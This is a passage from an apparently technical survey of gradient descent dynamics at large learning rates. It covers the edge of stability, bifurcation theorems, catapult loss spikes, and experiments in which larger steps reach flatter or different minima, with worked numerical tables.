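The extra term penalizes steep places, so gradient descent is mildly biased toward gentle slopes. Barrett and Dherin call this *implicit gradient regularization*. Including the term reduces the error of one step from order η² to order η³. They illustrate the effect with a model that predicts abx from an input x, where a and b are the weights. The model's minima form a curve, and larger learning rates took gradient descent to points on the curve where the weights were smaller and the landscape flatter. They also found support for the effect in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

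A parabola of curvature a shows where the correction breaks down. Each gradient descent update multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. Over the same interval, gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηa), and the corrected flow by e^(−ηa − (ηa)²/2).

| ηa | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
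| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

For small ηa, the correction removes most of the error. But the corrected flow follows an exponential, which is always positive, so it cannot jump across the valley. At ηa = 2.1, it predicts almost immediate convergence, while gradient descent diverges. The corrected flow therefore does not explain the swings or their effect on the sharpness.

Barrett and Dherin limit their result to "moderate" learning rates, which they thought overlapped substantially with those in common use. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that Barrett and Dherin's correction to gradient flow was a slight improvement in stable training but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. The local minima of the original loss are also local minima of the modified loss, so Barrett and Dherin conclude that, at moderate rates,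 implicit gradient regularization does not help gradient descent escape from them.

### Exact results from 2026

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives a formula for the change in loss over one update that involves no approximation. Let d be the change in the weights, and let r be the curvature in the direction of d, averaged along the step with more weight on its beginning. Then

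L(w_new) − L(w) = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

So an update lowers the loss if r is less than 2/η and raises it if r is greater. In the W-shaped landscape, the jump from x = 2 to x = −1 lowered the loss despite the high curvature at its start because r was 3.5, below 2/η = 4.

Litman then sums the formula over a whole run. If the loss stays bounded while the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by those squared lengths, has to approach 2/η. Litman takes this as the reason why training is forced to the edge from any starting point. But the condition on the steps doesn't always hold. On a gentle parabola, the steps shrink so fast that their squares have a finite sum, and the curvature never changes. The theorem shows that r must average close to 2/η if a run keeps taking sizeable steps, but it doesn't show why neural networks sharpen.

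Another set of results comes from bifurcation theory, which studies how the long-run behaviour of a system changes as a parameter crosses a critical value. When ηS passes 2 at a minimum, the minimum stops attracting nearby points. If the walls have the right shape, a stable bounce between two points takes its place. In one dimension the condition on the derivatives of the loss at the minimum is

3(L‴)² − L″L⁗ > 0

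*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) works this out for the W-shaped landscape. At the minimum x = 1, the second, third and fourth derivatives are 2, 6 and 6, so the expression equals 96 and the condition holds. The threshold is η = 1. At η = 1.1, the weight settles into a bounce between about 0.81 and 1.12, without converging or leaving its valley. This two-point bounce is stable up to η of about 1.24, after which a longer cycle replaces it.

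With a single variable, there is no flatter minimum nearby, so the bounce never ends. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) adds flatter minima by replacing the variable with a product of two weights, a and b, so that the loss is l(ab). The minima form a curve along which the sharpness is proportional to a² + b². If gradient descent starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for the learning rate η, it first settles into a bounce, then drifts along the curve towards flatter minima. It converges once the sharpness is just below 2/η.

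Gan proves this for any l that meets the condition above at its minimum, which extends earlier proofs to binary cross-entropy. For a target probability p, the expression equals p²(1 − p)²(2 − 6p + 6p²), which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If the target is exactly 0 or 1, the loss has no minimum at any finite point, so the theorem does not apply. For squared error the expression is zero, and other researchers have proved convergence separately.

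*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the argument to networks with more weights than training examples, whose minima form a continuous surface. The theorem concerns a minimum that has sharpness exactly 2/η and meets a many-dimensional version of the condition on the derivatives. If the sharpness also varies along the surface there, gradient descent from any nearby start converges to a minimum. The proof assumes a unique top eigenvalue and a loss that curves upwards in every direction off the surface. Gan reports evidence that real networks meet the derivative condition, but no theory explains why they should.

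These proofs and self-stabilization give different reasons why the swings stay bounded. In the bifurcation analysis, the shape of the walls limits the swings. In the equations of Damian and colleagues, the move to flatter ground limits them, and the size of the steady bounce does not depend on the shape of the walls. The two accounts apply to different stages of training. Gan's theorems start close to a minimum, where almost no slope remains to raise the sharpness, so the drift can bring the sharpness below the threshold permanently. In the middle of training, sharpening continues, and the weights have to keep bouncing to offset it.

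### Local on average

The central flow supports the view that training with large steps is still essentially local. Individual updates jump back and forth across a valley in the loss and can raise it, but the jumps nearly cancel. Averaged over these jumps, the weights follow a continuous path over hundreds of updates, and the loss along that path does not rise. If Carlsmith's point that SGD cannot "hop" to a distant goal is about this average path, the oscillation at the edge does little to weaken it.

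But the average path differs from the path of gradient flow. A larger learning rate keeps gradient descent out of more of the landscape, so it changes where the run goes as well as how fast. *Rod Flow* includes a two-weight example in which gradient flow converges to the nearest minimum, however sharp, while gradient descent bounces away until it finds one that is flat enough. A path that only descends can pass from one basin to another if the ridge between them slopes downhill and the pull towards lower sharpness points across it. The central-flow experiments did not test whether networks cross between basins this way.

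As gradient descent swings across the valley, it computes gradients on both walls, so the "local" information it uses comes from a neighbourhood as wide as the swings. Its average update therefore depends on how the curvature varies across that neighbourhood, which the gradient at the valley floor does not reveal.

All this evidence comes from full-batch training. With minibatches the path is random, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues say it is unclear whether SGD oscillates around any deterministic curve. Even with full batches, the central flow is least reliable at the largest learning rates and after the largest spikes, when a jump into another basin seems most likely. The researchers do not know whether a better equation could track these runs or whether the runs are too chaotic.

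## The catapult: a loss spike that ends in a flatter region

In most of the runs so far, the sharpness started below 2/η and climbed to it. With a large enough learning rate, the sharpness is already above 2/η at the initial weights. On a parabola, such a run diverges from the first update. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that neural networks often recover. The loss rises sharply for a few updates, the curvature drops, and the loss then falls to a flatter minimum than those reached with small learning rates. They call this the *catapult effect*. It involves the same feedback as self-stabilization, in which wide swings lower the sharpness, but it happens in one burst at the start of training.

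### A network with exact equations

Lewkowycz and colleagues explain the effect with a network that has one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinearity and a single training example, with input 1 and target 0. The weights are two vectors, u and v, of n numbers each. The output is

f = u·v/√n

and the loss is ½f², so all weights that give f = 0 are minima. As a measure of curvature they use

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

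λ is the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to the weights. It equals the sharpness at any minimum, and elsewhere differs from it by at most |f|/√n. In larger networks, λ is the top eigenvalue of the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix that measures how much an update on one example changes the output on another.

The gradient of the loss is fv/√n with respect to u and fu/√n with respect to v, so an update gives

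u_new = u − (ηf/√n)v

v_new = v − (ηf/√n)u

The product u_new·v_new has three parts: u·v, then −(ηf/√n)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), then (η²f²/n)(u·v). Dividing by √n and substituting f and λ gives

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f

Adding the squared lengths of u_new and v_new in the same way, and dividing by n, gives

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

These equations are exact, and they depend on the 2n weights only through f and λ. The first multiplies f by the parabola's multiplier, 1 − ηλ, plus a correction. Both the correction and the change in λ are proportional to f²/n, so a wide network behaves like a parabola until its output becomes large.

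### One catapult in numbers

Suppose n = 100, η = 1, f = 1 and λ = 3. The stability threshold 2/η is 2, so the starting point is too sharp. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the next update multiplies f.

| Update | Output f | Curvature λ | Loss | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | −1.99 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 | −1.95 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 | −1.80 |
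| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

For the first three updates, the run looks like divergence on a parabola. The output flips sign and nearly doubles in magnitude each time, while λ hardly changes. By then f²/n is about 0.5, and the swings start to flatten the landscape much faster, reducing λ from 2.79 to 0.71 over the next two updates.

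The output already shrinks at the fifth update, although λ is still 2.20 when that update begins. The correction η²f²/n is 0.83 at that point and cancels much of the overshoot. This correction disappears as f shrinks, and the run converges only because λ has meanwhile dropped below 2. From then on the output shrinks without changing sign, and λ settles at about 0.18, a seventeenth of its starting value.

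The catapult takes a little longer in a wider network. The output has to reach a size of about √n before λ changes noticeably, and it roughly doubles with each update here, so a network with a hundred times as many units needs only three or four more updates. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that in practical networks the catapult is over within about the first 100 updates.

### Three phases and their boundaries

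The two equations also show what happens at other learning rates when n is large. Let λ₀ be the initial curvature. If η is below 2/λ₀, the multiplier has absolute value below 1, so f shrinks immediately and λ stays almost constant. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the *lazy phase*, because the network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights.

The *catapult phase* occurs at learning rates η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. The output f grows, but ηλ − 4 is negative, so every update lowers the curvature λ, and lowers it more as f grows. In the *divergent phase*, above 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is positive, so growth in f raises λ, which makes f grow faster. With λ₀ = 3, the boundaries are at learning rates of about 0.67 and 1.33.

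The result depends on the order in which the width n and the number of updates go to infinity. If n goes to infinity while the number of updates stays fixed, λ never changes and training diverges at every learning rate above 2/λ₀. The catapult phase occurs in this limit only if the number of updates is allowed to grow with log n, which is why it was absent from the standard theory of infinitely wide networks.

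### Tests on real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predicted boundaries with minibatch SGD and mean squared error. One test used a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST, and another used a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many channels per layer, on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, λ stayed constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, λ fell below 2/η, though in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The loss spike lasted fewer than ten updates.

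ReLU networks kept training at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, above the predicted limit of 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues conjecture that this is typical of ReLU, perhaps because a separate mechanism lowers curvature. The limit for a tanh network was closer to the prediction.

The lower boundary depends on depth and width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the product of η and the initial sharpness at which the loss first spiked. It was 2.8 for a network with 5 layers and 512 channels, and about 37 for one with 10 layers and 128 channels, not far below the 48.5 at which training failed. Over much of the range in between, the sharpness dropped steeply while the loss fell, so a run can reach a flatter region without a spike. When they made the networks output zero at the start,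 the value at which the loss first spiked no longer depended on depth or width.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also expected the best test accuracy in the catapult phase, because earlier work had found that flat minima tend to perform well on new data. With a fixed number of updates, the best learning rate was always above 2/λ₀. But that comparison favours large rates, since a run with a tiny rate hardly moves from its starting point, so they repeated it with equal training time, defined as η times the number of updates. The Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀ once they lowered the rate at the end to equalize the minibatch noise. For a plain convolutional network, accuracy was about the same at all rates up to the maximum, and λ did not predict it. These experiments give good evidence for the flattening but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

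### Which losses allow a catapult

*Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines which loss functions produce catapults. It studies losses of the form F(xy), where x and y are two weights. These losses all have their minima on the curve xy = 1, and at any given minimum they all have the same sharpness, x² + y². They differ in how fast F grows far from the minima. Wang and colleagues call the exponent of that growth the *degree of regularity*, and a low degree counts as good regularity.

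If F grows no faster than linearly and η is between roughly 2.6/(x² + y²) and 4/(x² + y²), using the initial x and y, gradient descent provably converges from a wide range of starting points to a minimum with sharpness just under 2/η. If a run starts near a sharp minimum, where x and y are very unequal, the loss spikes before the run ends at a flatter minimum, where x and y are closer together. With squared error, where F grows quadratically, the catapult still occurs, but the sharpness doesn't settle near 2/η in the experiments.

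If F grows like the sixth power or faster, a large set of starting points produces no catapult. The sharpness ends at or below 1/η, and x and y stay about as unequal as they were. For these functions, curvature is greatest far from the minima, so gradient descent reaches flatter regions by moving towards the minima. For slowly growing functions, curvature is concentrated around the minima, so gradient descent has to move away from them to reach flatter regions, which raises the loss.

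In a toy three-layer network, the degree of the training loss is the degree of the loss function times that of the activation. Squared error has degree 2, ReLU 1 and tanh 0, so squared error with a cubed ReLU has degree 6. Batch normalization keeps the inputs to each activation bounded, lowering the degree to about 0. Wang and colleagues report that changing the loss or the activation had the predicted effects in larger networks, and that batch normalization restored catapults where they had disappeared. They stress that the theory covers only their family of functions.

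Classification losses behave differently. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* that a two-layer linear network can catapult under logistic loss when two identical inputs have opposite labels. A single-layer model cannot catapult on the same data because its loss is convex and has no flatter minimum to move to. At large learning rates, its weight bounces without settling at the minimum. If a straight line can separate the classes, the loss has no minimum at a finite point, and the three phases no longer apply.

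There need not be a divergent phase either. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proves that, from suitable starting weights, a three-parameter network can be trained with any sufficiently large learning rate. The first update raises the loss to a value proportional to η, and the second lowers it to a value exponentially small in η. The 4/λ₀ boundary is therefore specific to squared error.

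Catapults also have limits as an explanation of large learning rates. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that they occur when hidden layers change little in training and disappear when those layers change a lot. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) finds that, with the usual scaling of initial weights, the largest learning rate that a catapult can stabilize shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. Something else must therefore help wide networks tolerate larger rates.

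### Repeated catapults in minibatch training

With full batches and a fixed learning rate, a catapult usually happens once. Minibatch training can produce many, because each minibatch has its own loss and its own critical learning rate. Zhu, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catapults in SGD* (2023), using minibatches of one example and a learning rate above the critical value for only one example in the training set. The loss spiked only when SGD drew that example.

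They then trained three small networks on 128 CIFAR-10 images in minibatches of 32. Between 95% and 97% of the updates that raised the full training loss came from minibatches whose critical rate was below η. In larger tests, which included a Wide ResNet and a Vision Transformer, λ dropped at each spike and mostly rose or held steady in between. Random fluctuation would not produce that pattern, so the spikes in these runs were probably catapults.

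Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate how likely a large spike is when the two-layer network of Lewkowycz and colleagues is trained on one example at a time. All targets are zero, but the inputs differ. While the output is small, a training step on an example with input s multiplies it by 1 − ηλs². If the average of log|1 − ηλs²| over the examples is positive, the output tends to grow in the long run, and a large spike is almost certain.

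Suppose instead that ηλ = 3, and that half of the examples have s = 1 and half have s = ½. An example with s = 1 doubles the size of the output, and one with s = ½ cuts it to a quarter. The average logarithm of these factors is negative, so the output tends to shrink, but a run of examples with s = 1 can still cause a spike. If the network is wide enough, Gess and Heydecker's formula gives a chance on the order of one in five for a hundredfold rise in the loss, and about one in a hundred for a millionfold rise. Full-batch gradient descent would never spike here, because it multiplies the output by −0.875 at each step, which shrinks it. Gess and Heydecker also prove that a substantial drop in λ without a large spike is exponentially unlikely, so nearly all of the flattening in this model comes from the rare spikes.

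A catapult may also change what the network learns. Zhu and colleagues measured this with the *average gradient outer product*, a matrix that shows which input directions most affect the output. They compared the trained network's matrix with the target function's, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. On a synthetic task, full-batch training on 2,000 examples reached a similarity of 0.81 and a test loss of 0.74. Training with minibatches of five, which caused more catapults, reached a similarity of 0.95 and a test loss of 0.42. At a learning rate too small for catapults, minibatch size made little difference.

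Smaller minibatches add noise to every update, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of catapults. Zhu and colleagues found the same trend with full batches, where they triggered several catapults in a row by raising η each time the curvature had dropped. But each catapult came with a higher learning rate, which could also have contributed. There was no benefit when the target function depended on all input directions rather than just a few. Still, it seems clear that runs with catapults ended with different features, not just the same function at a flatter point.

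### Over a barrier, or along the valley?

Kalra and Barkeshli describe a common picture in which a catapult moves the network out of one basin and into a flatter one. The loss would rise and then fall if the network crossed a ridge between basins, but it would do the same if the network climbed the wall of its own basin and came down further along.

In the two-layer network, the curvature of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from any point is exactly √(λ² − 4f²/n), because gradient flow keeps this quantity constant and f is zero at the minimum. Each gradient descent update multiplies the quantity by |1 − η²f²/n|. In the worked example, gradient flow from the starting weights would end at a curvature of 2.99. Gradient flow started after four gradient descent updates would end at 1.24, and after five, at 0.21.

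Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, prove that in networks with one weight per layer, the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights keeps getting flatter as gradient descent proceeds. They find the same in practical architectures. So if each minimum has its own basin, even a small update can change basins. This doesn't necessarily involve crossing a barrier, because neighbouring minima can belong to one continuous valley floor.

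In the two-layer network, all the minima are connected. Shrinking u and v together keeps f at zero, so one can get from any minimum to any other without raising the loss. In the worked example, the loss falls steadily along the straight line from the first weights to the last, although the actual run climbed to 83 times its starting loss. The model therefore shows that a catapult needs no barrier, but not that real catapults never cross one. A target of 1 and a single hidden unit would create a barrier, since the minima xy = 1 then form two separate branches. With two or more hidden units, the branches join because one can rotate u and v together without changing their product.

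Kalra and Barkeshli looked for barriers in real networks by checking whether the loss rose above its starting value anywhere on the straight line between the weights before and after the catapult. In the 5-layer network, the loss spiked once η times the initial sharpness reached 2.8, but a barrier appeared only at 5.65. They found no barrier in the deeper, narrower network. Across architectures, barriers appeared only at learning rates large enough that both the loss and the sharpness spiked at first. They conclude that milder catapults end in the basin where they began.

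This conclusion is a little too strong. An untrained network has a high loss, so the test would not detect a ridge between two valleys if the ridge were lower than that. A barrier on the straight line also doesn't rule out a low path around it. The safest reading is that the network could have reached its destination without climbing at moderate rates, and that nobody has established whether it had to climb at the largest rates.

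Zhu and colleagues split the loss in full-batch runs into the part along the top five eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel and the rest. The spike was confined to the first part, while the rest fell almost without interruption. This explains why the loss returns so quickly to its level before the spike, and it fits a bounce between the walls of one valley better than a fresh start in another. But the networks were small and trained on 128 images. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) compares a loss spike in language models to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley, but the comparison alone does not establish whether the ball lands in another basin.

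Even a catapult that stays in the valley where it started is a problem for the view that training can only take steps that each improve performance. A downhill path to the final weights may exist, but gradient flow would not have taken it. In the worked example, gradient flow stops at a minimum about seventeen times as sharp as the one the catapult reaches.

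## Experiments in which a larger step leads to a different solution

A catapult ends in a flatter region, but it may get there without crossing a barrier. A more direct test of what large steps do is to start two runs from the same weights with different learning rates and compare where they go. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) does this with an image classifier, and also proves that on some landscapes the larger rate leads to a different minimum.

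### A sharp valley inside a gentle one

An example with a single weight x shows the idea behind the proof. Let the loss at x be the lower of two parabolas, x²/2 and 5(x − 10)² + 45. The first forms a broad valley with curvature 1 and a minimum at 0. The second cuts a narrow valley into the wall of the first, with curvature 10 and a minimum at 10. A ridge at about x = 9.58 separates the two minima.

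From x = 10.1, gradient descent with η = 0.05 halves its distance from 10 at every update and converges there. With η = 0.5, the narrow valley's curvature exceeds the stability threshold 2/η = 4, so each update multiplies the displacement from 10 by −4.

| Update | Weight x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 45.05 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 57.8 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

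The third update moves the weight past the ridge. The curvature there is well below the threshold, so gradient descent with the same learning rate now converges to a weight of 0.

Mohtashami and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of weights. They measure the curvature around a sharp minimum by a number μ such that, at a distance r from the minimum, the slope back towards it is at least μr. If η is above 2/μ, each update inside the sharp region multiplies the distance from the minimum by at least ημ − 1, which is more than 1. A run that starts at random therefore leaves the region with probability 1. It stays only if it lands exactly on the minimum, where the gradient is zero. With a small enough η, a run that starts in the region converges to the sharp minimum.

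The theorem needs stronger conditions to guarantee that the run reaches the other minimum after leaving the narrow valley. It requires the surroundings to curve much less than the narrow valley does. Let L be the greatest curvature in the surroundings, and let m play the role of μ for the slope towards the other minimum. Then μ must be greater than 2L²/m, and η must be between 2/μ and m/L². In the example L and m are both 1, so the narrow valley needs a curvature above 2 and η must be between 0.2 and 1.

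There are two more conditions. The other minimum must be far away compared with the width of the sharp region, though the example works at a shorter distance than the theorem demands. And everywhere outside the sharp region, the slope must point towards the other minimum, so that no third valley can catch the run. Taken strictly, this excludes even a rounded ridge, because the slope has to switch abruptly from one minimum to the other. (In the example, the two parabolas meet in a kink.)

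Real landscapes are unlikely to be this simple, and Mohtashami and colleagues do not claim that neural networks meet the conditions. They also describe how training can fail without the distance condition. If the sharp valley is a pit at the bottom of a broad bowl, a large step moves the weights out of the pit, the slope of the bowl leads them back, and the run never settles.

Large steps can also jump over a small region, which gradient flow cannot do because its path is continuous. In a one-dimensional test with 100 random starts, runs with larger learning rates more often jumped over a flat ledge near the starting points, although some still landed on it.

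Mohtashami and colleagues construct a landscape where minibatch noise cannot replace a large step. The landscape has a broad valley of curvature 2 near a narrow one of curvature 900. At a small learning rate, weak noise leaves some runs in the narrow valley, and noise strong enough to drive every run out of it also keeps throwing runs out of the broad one. With a learning rate η between 0.4 and 0.5 and a suitable amount of noise, every run ends up in the broad valley and stays there.

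### Two experiments with a ResNet-18

The two experiments used a ResNet-18, which is a ResNet with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization.

In the first experiment, Mohtashami and colleagues tested whether large learning rates help only because they amplify minibatch noise. They compared η = 0.01 with η = 0.001, and added a third set-up that also used η = 0.001 but repeated each minibatch for ten consecutive updates. Ten small updates on one minibatch produce about the same random displacement as one update ten times as large, as long as the minibatch's deviation from the full gradient changes little during those updates. Both small-rate set-ups made ten times as many updates as the large-rate one, so they could travel as far.

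The large rate gave the best test accuracy. Repeating the minibatches closed only part of the gap, and the results were similar on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Those runs used momentum. Without it, the gap remained and repeating the minibatches did not help at all. The control for noise is only approximate, because the network adapts to a minibatch over the ten updates, but the experiment is still decent evidence that the step length matters in its own right. It does not show what the large steps do, since test accuracy can't be used to tell which basin a run ended in.

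In the second experiment, Mohtashami and colleagues compared the paths the weights took at two learning rates. They first trained the network at a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) to bring it close to a minimum that a small rate would find. From those weights they ran full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, at 0.001 and at 0.01. At the larger rate, the loss rose sharply and then fell, and the weights moved in a different direction. The weights stayed on the new path even after the researchers cut the rate back to 0.001 at step 400.

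There was no minibatch noise in these runs, so the longer steps must have caused the change of direction. The stability threshold is 2,000 at the small rate and 200 at the large one, and the spike suggests that the sharpness was between the two after the first 20 epochs. Mohtashami and colleagues interpret the result as an escape from a local minimum, and add that implicit gradient regularization could not produce such an escape.

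Another of their measurements gives some reason for doubt. They computed the loss along straight lines from the common starting point to points on the large-rate path. The loss rose towards points early on the path, as expected during the spike, but fell towards later points. A straight downhill route therefore led from the start to where the large-rate run was going. There may still have been a barrier around the minimum that the small-rate run was approaching, but the measurements along these lines do not show one. The experiment does establish that a temporary increase in the learning rate can permanently redirect training.

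Mohtashami and colleagues do not count ordinary oscillation at the edge of stability as an escape, because the weights stay around the same centre. The smaller rises in the loss later in their run might be such oscillations. They conjecture that networks avoid sharp regions throughout training without visible spikes, but they did not measure this.

### Does the network learn a different function?

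Training can lead a network to different weights that compute the same function. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyses a case of this in linear networks that send the input through several parallel pathways and add up the results. Under gradient flow, the pathway that starts slightly ahead ends up producing the entire output.

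The solution in which one pathway learns the whole component is sharp. If a network has H pathways of L layers each and has to learn a single component of strength 1, the sharpness is L for this solution and L·H^(2/L − 1) for the balanced solution, in which all pathways contribute equally. For two pathways of 20 layers, these are 20 and about 10.7, so the one-pathway solution is unstable at learning rates above 0.1, while the balanced solution is stable up to about 0.19.

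At rates between these two, Kim and Lee's runs began as gradient flow would, with one pathway becoming dominant. Once the sharpness passed 2/η, the network started to oscillate, and the other pathway gradually contributed more to the output until the sharpness fell back to 2/η. A small tanh network behaved the same way. The one-pathway and shared solutions compute the same function. In the linear model, weakening one pathway while strengthening the other connects the two solutions without raising the loss, so the larger step had no barrier to cross.

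In other cases the function changes as well. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a small ReLU network to detect a signal in noise. Each input is a list of d noisy numbers, one of which also carries a signal, and the label is the sign of that signal. The network can filter out much of the noise by learning a negative *bias* b, a constant added to each number before the ReLU. For example, a unit with b = −0.5 outputs zero unless its number exceeds 0.5. Ahn and colleagues call such a unit a threshold neuron.

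For a simplified model of early training, Ahn and colleagues prove that the network learns threshold neurons only if the learning rate η exceeds a critical value of 8π/d². Below that value, the final bias differs from zero by an amount that shrinks like 1/d², while above it the bias falls by an amount that does not shrink as d grows. In their experiments d was 200, which puts the critical rate at about 0.00063. The bias hardly moved at η = 0.00025 and dropped clearly at 0.0025. They compared runs at equal training time, so the runs with larger rates had not simply gone further along the same path.

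The critical value of η comes from the stability threshold, 2/η. In the simplified model, the weights bounce across a valley of curvature d²g(b)²/2, where g(b) is the average output of a unit with bias b when its input is pure noise. At b = 0 this curvature is d²/(4π), which is greater than 2/η exactly when η is greater than 8π/d². Each bounce lowers b, which reduces the curvature, and the bouncing stops once g(b) is below 2/(d√η). At η = 0.0025, b has to fall to about −0.49, which is half a standard deviation of the noise below zero.

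A network with threshold neurons treats small inputs differently from one without them, and here it also had better test accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found that larger learning rates also lowered the biases in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with both full batches and minibatches. Their proof does not cover the ResNet-18, and even for the small network it leaves out the later stages of training. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), an overview of learning theory, describes a related result by Lu and colleagues. Under an assumption about the errors that remain during training, SGD at a large rate learns a weak feature shared by many examples, while at a small rate the weights for that feature barely change.

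In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples benefit from large steps. They trained a small network with full batches to tell automobiles from trucks, using η = 0.01 and mean squared error. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, they split the run in two. One branch kept the same rate and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other used half the rate. Halving the rate raised the second branch's threshold to 400, so that branch left the edge until its sharpness had risen to the new threshold.

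During that interval, they compared the two branches on four groups of 50 images:

| Group | Branch with the lower loss |
|---|---|
| Typical images of their class | Half rate |
| Images near the border between the classes | Half rate |
| Typical images with the wrong label | Edge of stability |
| Images shifted far away from the other class | Edge of stability |

The explanation builds on self-stabilization, in which a group of examples benefits if the push towards lower sharpness also lowers the group's own loss. As a proxy for this, Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient aligned with the top eigenvector of the Hessian. For the shifted images, the two were almost parallel when the run reached the edge of stability. When they instead shifted each image equally far in a random direction, the alignment fell sharply and most of the advantage disappeared. The gradient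 also has to stay large for the group to benefit. Under cross-entropy, it shrinks once the network is confident about an example, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

Since the two branches are identical up to the split, the change in learning rate must have caused the difference. It is less clear how long the difference lasts. When Kwag and colleagues split the run well after it had reached the edge, the branches ended up with similar results. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew, and they used a single random seed to test how it carries over to new images.

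In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) give an example where the difference remains at the end of training. They study a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and summarizes it in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network multiplies this state by a matrix W and adds a contribution from the new item. The influence of an item from k steps ago therefore depends on the k-th power of W.

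If the hidden state is large enough and the data are varied enough, training on sequences of a fixed length determines these influences up to that length but not beyond it. All solutions with the lowest possible training loss then make the same predictions on sequences up to the training length, but their predictions on longer sequences can differ by any amount. Over 100 steps, a component of the hidden state with an eigenvalue of 0.95 shrinks to 0.6% of its size, whereas one with an eigenvalue of 1.05 grows about 130-fold.

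In the experiments, runs that reached the edge of stability did worse on long sequences than runs at smaller learning rates, and the larger the rate, the worse they did. Larger rates also tended to produce larger eigenvalues among the components that matter for the output. Kamber and Parhi note that in earlier experiments on Transformers, large rates instead improved performance on long inputs. So the learning rate can determine how a model behaves in situations that training never covered, but whether a larger rate helps seems to depend on the model.

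### Close to the largest rate that converges

The outcome depends on the step size in a much less orderly way when η is near the largest value at which training still converges. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) calculate this value exactly for the loss ½(u·v − y)², where u and v are vectors of weights and y is a target number. For y = 0 it is 4/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), computed from the initial u and v, which matches the upper end of the catapult phase. From almost every starting point, gradient descent reaches a minimum if η is below this value and fails to reach one if η is above it.

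Just below the limit, the end point is extremely sensitive to the starting point. Liang and Montúfar prove that arbitrarily close to any start on the boundary, there are starts that lead to minima of every possible sharpness up to 2/η. In the two-layer network used earlier to explain the catapult, with n = 100, η = 1 and a starting curvature of 3.99, just under the limit of 4, starting outputs of 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 lead to final curvatures of 1.67, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.57.

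*Weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, makes it hard to predict even whether gradient descent will converge. The boundary between starting points from which it converges and those from which it diverges becomes a fractal, a shape with fine detail at every scale. Liang and Montúfar reduce this boundary to a curve in the plane and estimate the curve's dimension as 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve.

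This model also gives a clear example of gradient descent crossing a barrier. If u and v are single numbers, y is positive and the penalty is not too strong, there are exactly two minima, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every path between them passes through points of higher loss. At small learning rates, gradient descent provably converges to the nearer minimum. At rates close to the limit, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point determine which minimum it reaches. The two minima are mirror images with the same loss, sharpness and product uv, so crossing the barrier does not lead to a better solution.

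Liang and Montúfar found similar behaviour in a setting their theorems do not cover, a three-layer ReLU network trained with full batches on two classes of CIFAR-10. At moderate learning rates, the final sharpness was close to 2/η, as expected at the edge of stability. At the highest rates, 2/η was still an upper limit, but the final sharpness jumped erratically from one learning rate to the next and took almost every value below that limit.

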